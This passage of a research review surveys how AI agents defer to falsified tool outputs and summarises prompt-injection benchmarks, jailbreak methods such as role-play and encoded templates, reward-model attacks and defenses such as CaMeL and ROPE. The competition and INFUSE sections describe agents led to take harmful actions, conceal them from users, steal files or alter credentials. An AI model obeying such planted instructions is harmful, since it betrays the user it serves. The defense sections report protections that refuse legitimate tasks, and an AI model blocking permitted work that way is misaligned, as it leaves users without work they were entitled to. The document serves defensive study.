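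*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) found similar deference even when the model had direct evidence. A vision-language model was given photographs of objects that were certainly present, together with a detector's report. When the report agreed with the photograph, the model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the report falsely said that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 0.142. An instruction to distrust reports that contradict the image raised the probability only to 0.461.

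### When the agent can check the result

An agent can correct a false result only if it has access to better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with small data tables on subjects such as sales and inventory. Their software changed a tool's output but left the table intact. For example, if an agent asked which store had the highest revenue, the tool might return the right amount with the wrong store's name, but the agent could still read the original rows.

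A GPT model completed 92 to 99 percent of 118 tasks with unaltered tools and 59 to 67 percent with altered ones, depending on the software that ran the agent. On 34 numerical tasks run with one of these software packages, altering the tools reduced GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate from 100 to 32 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 100 to 68 percent. These averages include some runs in which the agent never received an altered result.

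When the attack altered only one result, running the agent a second time was a strong defense, even without an instruction to be suspicious, because the second run could obtain unaltered data. When the attack could also alter later results, agents sometimes checked and still gave the false answer, because the check could return false evidence too. Repeating a call therefore protects against an attacker who can interfere once, but is less reliable against one who controls the tool. Defending against an attacker who controls the tool requires evidence from a source that attacker doesn't control.

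An attacker might also do damage by hiding information. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models with the pages that supported the correct answers blocked. Without search, the models gave at least one correct answer in four attempts for 26.1 percent of questions on average. With search but without the supporting pages, this fell to 6.2 percent. For MiniMax M2.5, it fell from 44.5 to 8.0 percent. Some of the drop could come from agents reasonably declining to give answers they could not support. But the result suggests that an attacker who can suppress pages may not need to create fake ones.

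### Attempts to reduce overreliance

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt with six models. They instructed the agent to compare results with what it already knew, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, or to report conflicts to the user. The table shows accuracy when the tool returned correct results and the adoption rate when it returned plausible false ones.

| Tool and measure | Original prompt | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
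|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The verification prompt made agents adopt fewer false results from all three tools and had almost no effect on accuracy when the results were correct. The comparison prompt reduced adoption more for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct information. Even with the best prompt, agents still adopted more than two thirds of false search results.

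Labels had an effect of similar size. When search results were labeled as low-reliability and the prompt included an instruction to consider the label, average adoption fell from 75.4 to 70.3 percent. With a high-reliability label, it was 74.9 percent. Such labels help only if someone other than the attacker assigns them.

Changing the models produced mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on pairs of responses to the same false search result, so that they would prefer the response that resisted it. A Qwen model improved the most. Its adoption rate fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent, but its accuracy with correct results also fell, from 92.8 to 91.1 percent. In another experiment, simple classifiers could tell from a model's internal activity, almost without error, whether the code executor's output was true or false. Shifting the activity in the direction that distinguished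 the two usually reduced adoption, but the strongest shift also lowered accuracy with correct results. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the falsehood that the models did not fully use.

Agents could also make fewer tool calls. Liu and colleagues recorded a vision agent's preferred answer before and after each of 15,782 calls. In 11.8 percent of cases, the call changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in 9.9 percent it changed a right answer to a wrong one. The remaining calls did not immediately change whether the answer was right. Liu and colleagues then trained a small classifier to block calls that were unlikely to help, which cut the average from 2.73 to 1.02 calls per question and largely preserved accuracy. An attacker can't influence a result that the agent never requests, but the researchers designed the classifier to reduce computation and did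 not test it against attacks.

### Code in place of reasoning

Tools may also change how a model reasons even when they work perfectly. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models on competition mathematics problems, with and without a code interpreter. They chose problems for which code was useful but not sufficient. For example, a model asked for the smallest value of an expression might use code to try many numbers and report the smallest result, without proving that no smaller value exists.

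They tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 1,000 problems and measured reasoning only in solutions with the right final answer. GPT-5 also compared the reasoning in each model's solutions with and without code, and counted the steps of a reference solution that each solution left out. A separate model trained to grade mathematics scored the individual steps.

| Average of seven models | Without code | With code |
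|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution left out | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons of reasoning won | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| Step score | 76.7% | 71.1% |

Access to code generally improved the models' answers but worsened their reasoning on all three measures. However, the judge preferred the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 and, narrowly, o4-mini when they had code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's step score rose. GPT-4.1-mini gave slightly fewer correct answers with code. All seven models left out more steps of the reference solutions with code, but a valid solution can take a different route.

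Part of the difference may come from which solutions were compared. If code lets a model solve harder problems, its correct solutions will include more of those problems, and its reasoning on them may be weaker even without code. This could matter most for o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 45.1 to 64.4 percent. Difficulty could also help explain why reasoning was worse in solutions with more tool calls, since harder problems may require more calls. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, they found that code had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3 percent of them.

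They also tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Instructing the model to treat code only as a source of hints raised the judge's rating of its reasoning but reduced correct answers from 27.0 to 25.1 percent. Training it on pairs of solutions, in which the preferred one reasoned more fully, improved its reasoning without giving up the tool's advantage. Correct answers rose to 27.6 percent and the model left out fewer steps, although its step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3 percent.

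The experiment did not include an attacker, and the interpreter always ran correctly. A model that relies on a numerical search without proving the result may be less likely to notice a false output, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with altered outputs. The loss of reasoning may also be temporary. Each model had the same parameters with and without the tool, so removing the tool restores the original behavior. Training with tools could have more lasting effects.

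### Whether training with tools creates dependence

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to call tools even when it doesn't need them. *SAAS* (2026) tracked a search agent trained with rewards only for correct final answers. Within 50 training steps, the agent searched in almost every run, even for questions it could answer from memory. *AdaSearch* (2025) found that Search-R1, an agent trained in a similar way, searched on every question. Search-R1 was also more accurate than a version trained without search.

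The reward explains much of this behavior. If a model already knows an answer, searches anyway and gets the answer right, ordinary training reinforces the search along with everything else in that run. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, gave each step its own credit instead:

credit for a step = estimated chance of success after it − estimated chance before it.

A search earns a reward of 0.5 if it raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.7, and no reward if it leaves the chance at 0.9. On questions it could answer from memory, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way used tools 53 percent less than one trained with a version of the Search-R1 method, and was 9.8 percentage points more accurate. The unnecessary searches therefore came from the training method and were not needed for high accuracy. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) also describes a model that answered more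 questions correctly without searching after reinforcement learning than before it.

More calls give an attacker more opportunities, but they don't show that the model has lost the ability to work alone. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested this most directly. They trained two vision-language models by reinforcement learning with a tool that enlarges part of an image, then repeated the training without the tool. Afterwards, they tested both versions without it:

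| Model | Trained with the tool | Trained without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Training with the tool made almost no difference to accuracy without it. Ma and colleagues also tracked the models during training and split the change in accuracy into two parts:

change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the tool's advantage.

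The second part accounted for 30 percent of the total movement for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 percent for Qwen3-VL. Accuracy without the tool rose during training for both models, and for Qwen3-VL it rose faster than accuracy with the tool. Training also reduced the number of correct answers that became wrong when the tool was available. These results are evidence against the idea that training with tools makes models unable to perform well without them.

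The result may not extend to search. Enlarging an image only shows the model what was already in the picture, whereas a search engine supplies facts that the model may not have, so training with search could make the model rely less on its own memory. Ma and colleagues' test also measures how well the model answers without the tool, not how much it trusts the tool's output. A model can keep its full ability to answer alone and still defer to a false result, and a high override rate indicates this deference.

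To test whether training increases that trust, researchers would need to compare override rates after the same training with and without tools. Two of the training experiments by Yang and colleagues come close to this test, but they measured adoption rates and deliberately included false search results. One trained models on examples of successful answers, including some that did not adopt false results. The other used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false.

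| Adoption of false search results | Before training | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 83.1% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 68.8% | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 67.2% | 71.6% | 68.1% |

Adoption rose for two of the three models in both experiments, even though the training was meant to reduce it. But neither experiment included a comparison with similar training without the search tool, so practice with tools may not have caused the rise.

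Training without tools can also affect how a model uses them. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on tool use made a model more likely to hallucinate tools when it had no suitable one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without tools had the same effect. These results support a link between optimization and unreliable tool use, but the cause may be training for reasoning in general.

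Developers can also train a model to need its tools less. The method in *Tool-to-Self* (2026) starts with working visual tools and gradually stops running them, so the model has to produce their output itself. A hidden copy of each tool still runs during training, and the model earns a reward when its output agrees with the copy's. If the model learns to do this well, it no longer needs an outside result that an attacker could falsify, although it may make errors that the real tool would have prevented.

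## Measurements of what robustness costs in accuracy

If a model's accuracy depends partly on fragile inputs, a version trained to ignore those inputs should be less accurate. Researchers can estimate this loss by comparing the accuracy of adversarially trained and ordinary networks on unaltered inputs.

### How researchers measure the cost

Adversarial training can be mixed with ordinary training in any proportion. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, write the combined loss as

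ordinary loss + β · (loss on the attacked image − ordinary loss).

The parameter β sets how much weight training gives to attacked images. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and with β = 1 the network learns only from attacked images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β from ½ to 1 increased robust accuracy from 40.1 to 44.4 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 87.3 to 84.3 percent.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so a fair comparison needs a standard attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two follow the model's gradient, the direction of change that raises its loss fastest. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth uses only the model's outputs and tries random changes to square regions of the image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all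 four attacks fail. The fully adversarially trained ResNet-18 above scored 48.3 percent against a single gradient-based attack but 44.4 percent against AutoAttack.

RobustBench lists each robust model's clean accuracy, but not how accurate the same network would have been after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects comparisons between the two for 186 robust models in four settings. The gaps show how many percentage points less accurate the robust models are on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

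| Setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched design | Mean gap, exact matches only | Ten most robust: mean gap to median ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 |
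| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.6 |

Only two robust models were more accurate than their matched ordinary network, each by 0.4 points. None reached the accuracy of the best ordinary model, and the mean gap to that model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 points.

### Problems with the comparison

Bunzel found accuracies after ordinary training for 184 of the models, but only 90 of these come from exactly the same design, and the rest are approximate matches. For example, Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16, a popular design for robust models, with WideResNet-40-8, which has fewer and narrower layers. If the larger network would also be more accurate after ordinary training, this comparison understates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust.

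The CIFAR-100 average seems to contain an error in the other direction. For the most robust model, Bunzel gives a clean accuracy of 75.13 percent and a gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the matched ordinary network scored 95.34 percent, the figure listed for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75 percent on CIFAR-100. The exact-match average of 14.0 points is more reliable because it leaves this comparison out, although it covers only ten models.

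Comparing robust and ordinary networks of the same design doesn't control for differences in training. For ImageNet, Bunzel deliberately used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although better recipes exist for some of the same designs. If the robust models had more modern training, the comparison could understate the loss in accuracy. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also learned from additional data, which may have reduced their accuracy gaps.

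The best ordinary models had an even larger advantage in data. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra images, but the best ImageNet accuracy stayed at 91.0 percent. That result is from CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of captioned images outside ImageNet, so the filter evidently missed it. The gap between the robust models and the best ordinary model therefore reflects differences in data and design as well as the accuracy lost by making models robust. The comparison also includes no robust model from after 2024.

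### Attempts to close the gap

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed since 2020. Robust ImageNet models published that year averaged 60.3 percent clean accuracy, 30 points below the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024, the average was 77.4 percent and the gap was about 14 points. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from about 15 points in 2020 to 6 in 2023, then rose to 8 in 2024. These averages depend on which models researchers happened to publish, and some of the improvement came from better network designs.

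Training on more data can improve the combination of clean and robust accuracy that a model achieves. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes such improvements to methods that use unlabeled images. Developers can also generate the additional images. Bunzel cites a 2023 method that uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, among the training procedures that have reduced the conflict between clean and robust accuracy.

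MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one without further training. Its clean accuracy of 95.2 percent was the highest among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the per-pixel setting. This doesn't show that robust features alone are enough for such accuracy, because one of the two classifiers is an ordinary one.

Wang, Mo and colleagues combine the networks themselves. They train one copy on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, and keep a running average of the two copies' parameters. After a warm-up, they periodically reset both copies to this average. The final network is the average, so it is no larger than a normal one. The table compares this network with standard adversarial training, giving clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack with per-pixel changes.

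| Dataset and network | Standard adversarial training | *Generalist++* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 44.4% | 89.1% / 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.1% / 23.9% | 63.0% / 24.0% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-32-10 | 57.7% / 25.6% | 66.7% / 26.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0% / 35.0% | 65.5% / 35.9% |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% / 38.1% | 68.9% / 39.6% |

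Both accuracies rose in every case, though the gains on ImageNet were small and came from a test of 5,000 images.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of the attack on each training image. They identified images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size can make it misclassify. Weakening the training attacks on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy, whereas weakening them on the other images made the network much less robust. Their full method, which also adds a term to the training loss, improved both accuracies over standard adversarial training in five of six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, clean accuracy fell by 0.06 points. The gains were mostly below two points.

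Training methods that use less compute can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. *SORA* (2026) uses a single attack step per training image instead of many. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it reached 57.3 percent clean and 18.6 percent robust accuracy, outperforming other strong fast methods on both.

### Why the gap does not identify its cause

If a method raises both clean and robust accuracy, earlier training was not making the best possible trade-off between them. On CIFAR-10, the averaged ResNet-18 recovered more than half of the gap in clean accuracy between standard adversarial training (84.3 percent) and the ordinary ResNet-18 in Bunzel's comparison (93.0 percent). The gap measured so far therefore looks largely like a limit of present methods. Some smaller loss of accuracy may still be unavoidable, as in the classification task of Tsipras and colleagues. Rising scores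 can't rule that out, and no robust model has yet matched the best ordinary ones.

The size of the gap also doesn't show why the robust network is less accurate. The network may have given up useful but fragile features, or robust training may need more data or parameters than the network had. The experiment with weakened attacks suggests a third cause. Wang, Ye and colleagues argue that forcing a network to fit strongly attacked versions of images near its decision boundary makes the boundary needlessly complicated, so the network makes more mistakes on new images. This would reduce accuracy even if the network gave up no useful features.

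A model that recovers clean accuracy without losing robustness may have done so by using fragile features. The averaged ResNet-18 still misclassifies more than half of the CIFAR-10 images under attack. It could use fragile features to classify those same images correctly when nobody attacks them, and its robust accuracy would not change.

Removing the fragile features from the data is a more direct test, but it has a similar problem. Ordinary training on the "robust" version of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues built lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, more than twice the drop from adversarial training on the original images. The rebuilt images had probably lost some robust information too, so the drop likely overstates how much the fragile features contributed to accuracy.

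### What protection costs agents

For agents, the corresponding measure is the share of tasks they complete with and without protection. Many tasks require an agent to read untrusted text, but its designers can limit what that text influences. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two language models to do this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

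1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text. It writes a program that specifies which tools to call and when.
2. Software runs the program and keeps the tools' outputs hidden from the privileged model.
3. If a step requires reading untrusted text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which cannot call tools.
4. The software records where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that violates a security policy.

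Suppose a user asks a system to send a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the actions without seeing the notes, so an instruction hidden in them might distort the summary but cannot add a step that emails the notes to an attacker. The same restriction makes some legitimate requests impossible, such as "do everything on my online to-do list", because the model would have to plan the actions without seeing the list.

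Most measurements of this loss of accuracy use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks such as paying bills and booking hotels, with or without planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several defenses on 57 AgentDojo tasks. DRIFT derives an expected sequence of actions from the request and evaluates departures from it, while Progent writes rules about which tool calls to allow. The attack columns show how often an automated attacker succeeded after revising its planted text over six rounds.

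| Model | Tasks completed, no defense | CaMeL | DRIFT | Progent | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 49.1% | 63.2% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 50.9% | 73.7% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 66.7% | 57.9% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 59.6% | 78.9% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
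| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 45.6% | 63.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced an attack rate that was already below 2 percent and lowered task completion by 30 points. Each figure comes from one run, in which a single task accounts for almost two points, so small differences mean little.

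Four of the six researchers behind this test also designed a competing defense. Other recent measurements come from rival designs too, but they agree that CaMeL is expensive:

- *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its security policies switched on. The paper's own design completed roughly twice as many.
- In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, compared with 59 each for Progent and SecureClaw.
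- *Kairos* (2026), from October, gives completion rates of 40.4 percent for CaMeL, 82.1 percent for Progent and about 85 percent for Kairos.

The security policies seem to cause much of the loss in accuracy. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes another system, TypeGuard, that completed 15 of 21 workplace-messaging tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers note that many of the tasks require moving data in ways that no secure policy would allow, and suggest asking the user to confirm such steps.

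Some defenses reduce task completion little or not at all. *AgentDojo* found that several simple ones increased it, perhaps because they emphasized the user's instructions. In *AutoDojo*, reminding GPT-4o-mini of the user's request raised completion slightly, from 66.7 to 68.4 percent, but 40.4 percent of attacks still succeeded. A weak test can make a defense look stronger than it is. PIGuard, a filter for planted instructions, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the revised attacks got through.

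The loss in accuracy also depends on the tasks. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended requests, in which an agent often has to find out from emails or files what to do next. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7 percent of AgentDyn tasks without protection, 18.3 percent with DRIFT, 6.7 percent with Progent and none with CaMeL. Progent thus lowered GPT-4o-mini's completion rate by 40 percentage points on AgentDyn, compared with 3.5 on the AgentDojo tasks. *INFUSE* (2026) found that a version of Progent adapted to command-line agents cut completed tasks by 64 to 75 percent for three of four models without clearly reducing attacks.

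ROPE, the competing defense, lets the agent read everything and change its plan, but checks the origin of sensitive values such as the recipient of a payment. If the user asks for a reply to Lily, ROPE accepts an address from a message whose sender the email system has verified as Lily, but not one that appears only in a stranger's message. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7 percent of the AgentDyn tasks, and only 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded. Much of the loss in task completion under earlier designs was therefore avoidable.

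Part of the remaining loss in accuracy is harder to avoid. Across both benchmarks and all the models tested, agents protected by ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks with no attack present. ROPE refused a tool call in 96 of these. In 83 of the 96, the value the agent needed appeared only in text an attacker could have written. One user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only on the bill. ROPE couldn't distinguish the real number from one an attacker had substituted, so it refused the payment. A verified digital signature from the electricity company could solve this problem, but a more capable model alone could not establish who wrote the number.

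Other losses may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Across five models, the loss in completed tasks tended to be smaller for more capable models, and it was modest for the strongest ones. However, they ran CaMeL without security policies, so the result covers the loss from planning without seeing untrusted text but not the loss from refusing to act on it.

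## Comparisons of weaker and stronger, general and specialized models

If training for capability makes systems exploitable, the most capable models should tend to be the easiest to attack. Two large tests of prompt injection covered enough models to check for this pattern.

### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, most of them from 2025, and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios involved agents that called tools, edited code or operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks.

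In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an attacker has written one of the emails in the inbox. The attacker's text must make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, the attacker must similarly make the agent take a harmful action and then hide it from the user.

The threat model favors the attacker. Participants controlled only one piece of text, but they saw the whole conversation before writing it and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess much of this. However, participants could not continue an attack over several turns, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed.

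The share of all attempts that succeeded, including attempts that participants never submitted for judging, ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, so persistence worked even against the most robust model. Participants eventually hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

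Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack (r = −0.31), but with so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear about 30 percent of the time even if there were no relationship (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 percent against Kimi K2. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

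Within a model family, where training methods are more alike, the stronger models did better. Attacks succeeded 1.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent against Opus 4.5. The competition ran Haiku with its reasoning mode on and the other two with theirs off. Reasoning seemed to make Kimi K2 more robust in a later test. If it also helped Haiku, the gap between Haiku and the other two would be larger with reasoning off for all three.

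### Attacks that carry over to weaker models

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

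The attacks on Opus 4.5 mostly exploited a weakness that the other models shared, which is evidence against the idea that capability training creates new weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the shared weakness is a general flaw in how models learn to follow instructions. If capability training did create new weaknesses, attacks on the strongest models should often fail against weaker ones, which would lack those weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Go, where their adversary beat the final KataGo network but did poorly against a very early one. The set of 44 attacks on Opus 4.5 is small, though, and some of them may have exploited weaknesses specific to that model.

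In the rerun, 45 percent of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against Gemini 3 Pro. This difference is not reliable evidence of progress between generations, because the set included attacks that participants had developed against the older model but none developed against the newer one. A fair comparison would give attackers the same opportunity to work on both.

### Long tasks at the command line

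In the competition, people kept revising their attacks. *INFUSE* instead runs a fixed set of 56 attacks against 19 models that carry out long command-line tasks, such as debugging a program or setting up a server. The attacks are in files, program output and other material that the models read during these tasks.

The benchmark measures attack success in two ways. A language model reads the record of each run and judges whether the planted text influenced the agent's actions, and software checks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file or altered login credentials. Without defenses, the average success rate across models was 19.6 percent according to the language model and 15.4 percent according to the software. The table shows results for some of the models.

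| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success, judge | Attack success, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 17.5% | 29.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 45.0% | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 72.5% | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 67.5% | 25.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
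| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

The pattern within families is less consistent here than in the competition. The larger Llama model resisted attacks better than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen2.5 model resisted them less well than its smaller counterpart, and GPT-5 was about three times as vulnerable as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it still completed in 94.3 percent of attacked runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate according to the judge, 3.2 percent, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure isn't evidence of robustness.

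Across models, the judge's success rate had a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. This correlation is as weak as the one found in the competition, and the published plot omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, two of the most capable models.

The answer depends on how capability is measured. One measure is the share of the benchmark's own tasks that a model completes without an attack. Across the 18 models with published figures, the correlation between this share and attack success is about +0.07 when the judge measures attack success and +0.46 when the software does. The second figure falls to about +0.34 without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and with so few models it could still be chance. But a plausible reason for it is that a weak agent may try to follow a planted instruction and fail, while a competent one does what the attacker asked. According to the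 judge, attacks influenced Llama 3.2 more often than GPT-5, but the software detected damage more often after attacks on GPT-5. Capability can therefore make a successful injection more harmful without making the model easier to influence.

Models that took more steps on unattacked tasks tended to have higher attack success rates, with a correlation of about 0.50. Some other difference between the models probably explains this, rather than longer tasks exposing them to more hostile text. If the extra steps themselves caused the failures, a single model's longer runs should also fail more often than its shorter ones, but *INFUSE* found almost no such relationship within models (r ≈ 0.00).

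A simple instruction to ignore injected commands had a larger effect on attack success than most differences between models. Across five models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent. The starting rate is high because the test used tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, so the reduction can't be applied to the whole benchmark. Completion of ordinary tasks rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 16.9 points for a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. A developer would have to test the instruction on the particular model they use, and against attackers who know about it.

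The software around the model matters too. When the researchers repeated 456 successful combinations of model, task and attack in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4 percent succeeded again. Some would probably have failed if repeated in the original software, so the change of tools may not account for the whole drop.

### Larger language models and the price of an attack

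Models in the same family but of different sizes allow a closer comparison. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 to make them comply with harmful requests. They used three methods:

- A gradient attack adds a string of tokens to the request and changes them one at a time, using the model's weights to find promising replacements.
- A rewriting attack has another language model revise the request after each failure.
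- A template attack puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play or an encoded message.

Each attack had up to ten attempts per request. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average computation needed to reach 50 percent success, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
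| 0.5 billion | 99%; 20.0 | 99%; 15.5 | 99%; 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 81%; 173.7 | 97%; 33.9 | 98%; 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 73%; 399.7 | 97%; 38.9 | 94%; 22.8 |

The largest model was clearly harder to beat with the gradient attack, but attacks that needed fewer resources still worked almost every time. An attacker will normally choose one of those instead, so the extra resistance to the gradient attack offers little protection.

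The 20-fold rise in the cost of the gradient attack also overstates how much better the large model resists it. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate the cost of processing text as

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step of the attack takes roughly 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to fool. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from the additional steps the attack needed. Total compute matters to an attacker who has to run the model, but it is a poor measure of how well the model recognizes a harmful request.

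Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and larger ones were not consistently harder to attack than smaller ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested three reward models of different sizes from the same developer against four kinds of attack. Three kinds edited a bad answer until it scored higher than a good one. The fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeded if the score rose at all.

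| Parameters | Simple edits to letters and words | Gradient-guided edits | Natural-looking word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the most resistant to edits, and the largest was about as vulnerable as the smallest. Inserted sentences worked more often on larger models. Their success rate on the largest model was still low, but they were chosen at random, and an attacker who could query the model might search for better ones. The 8-billion-parameter model started from a different release of Llama than the other two, so size may not explain all the differences.

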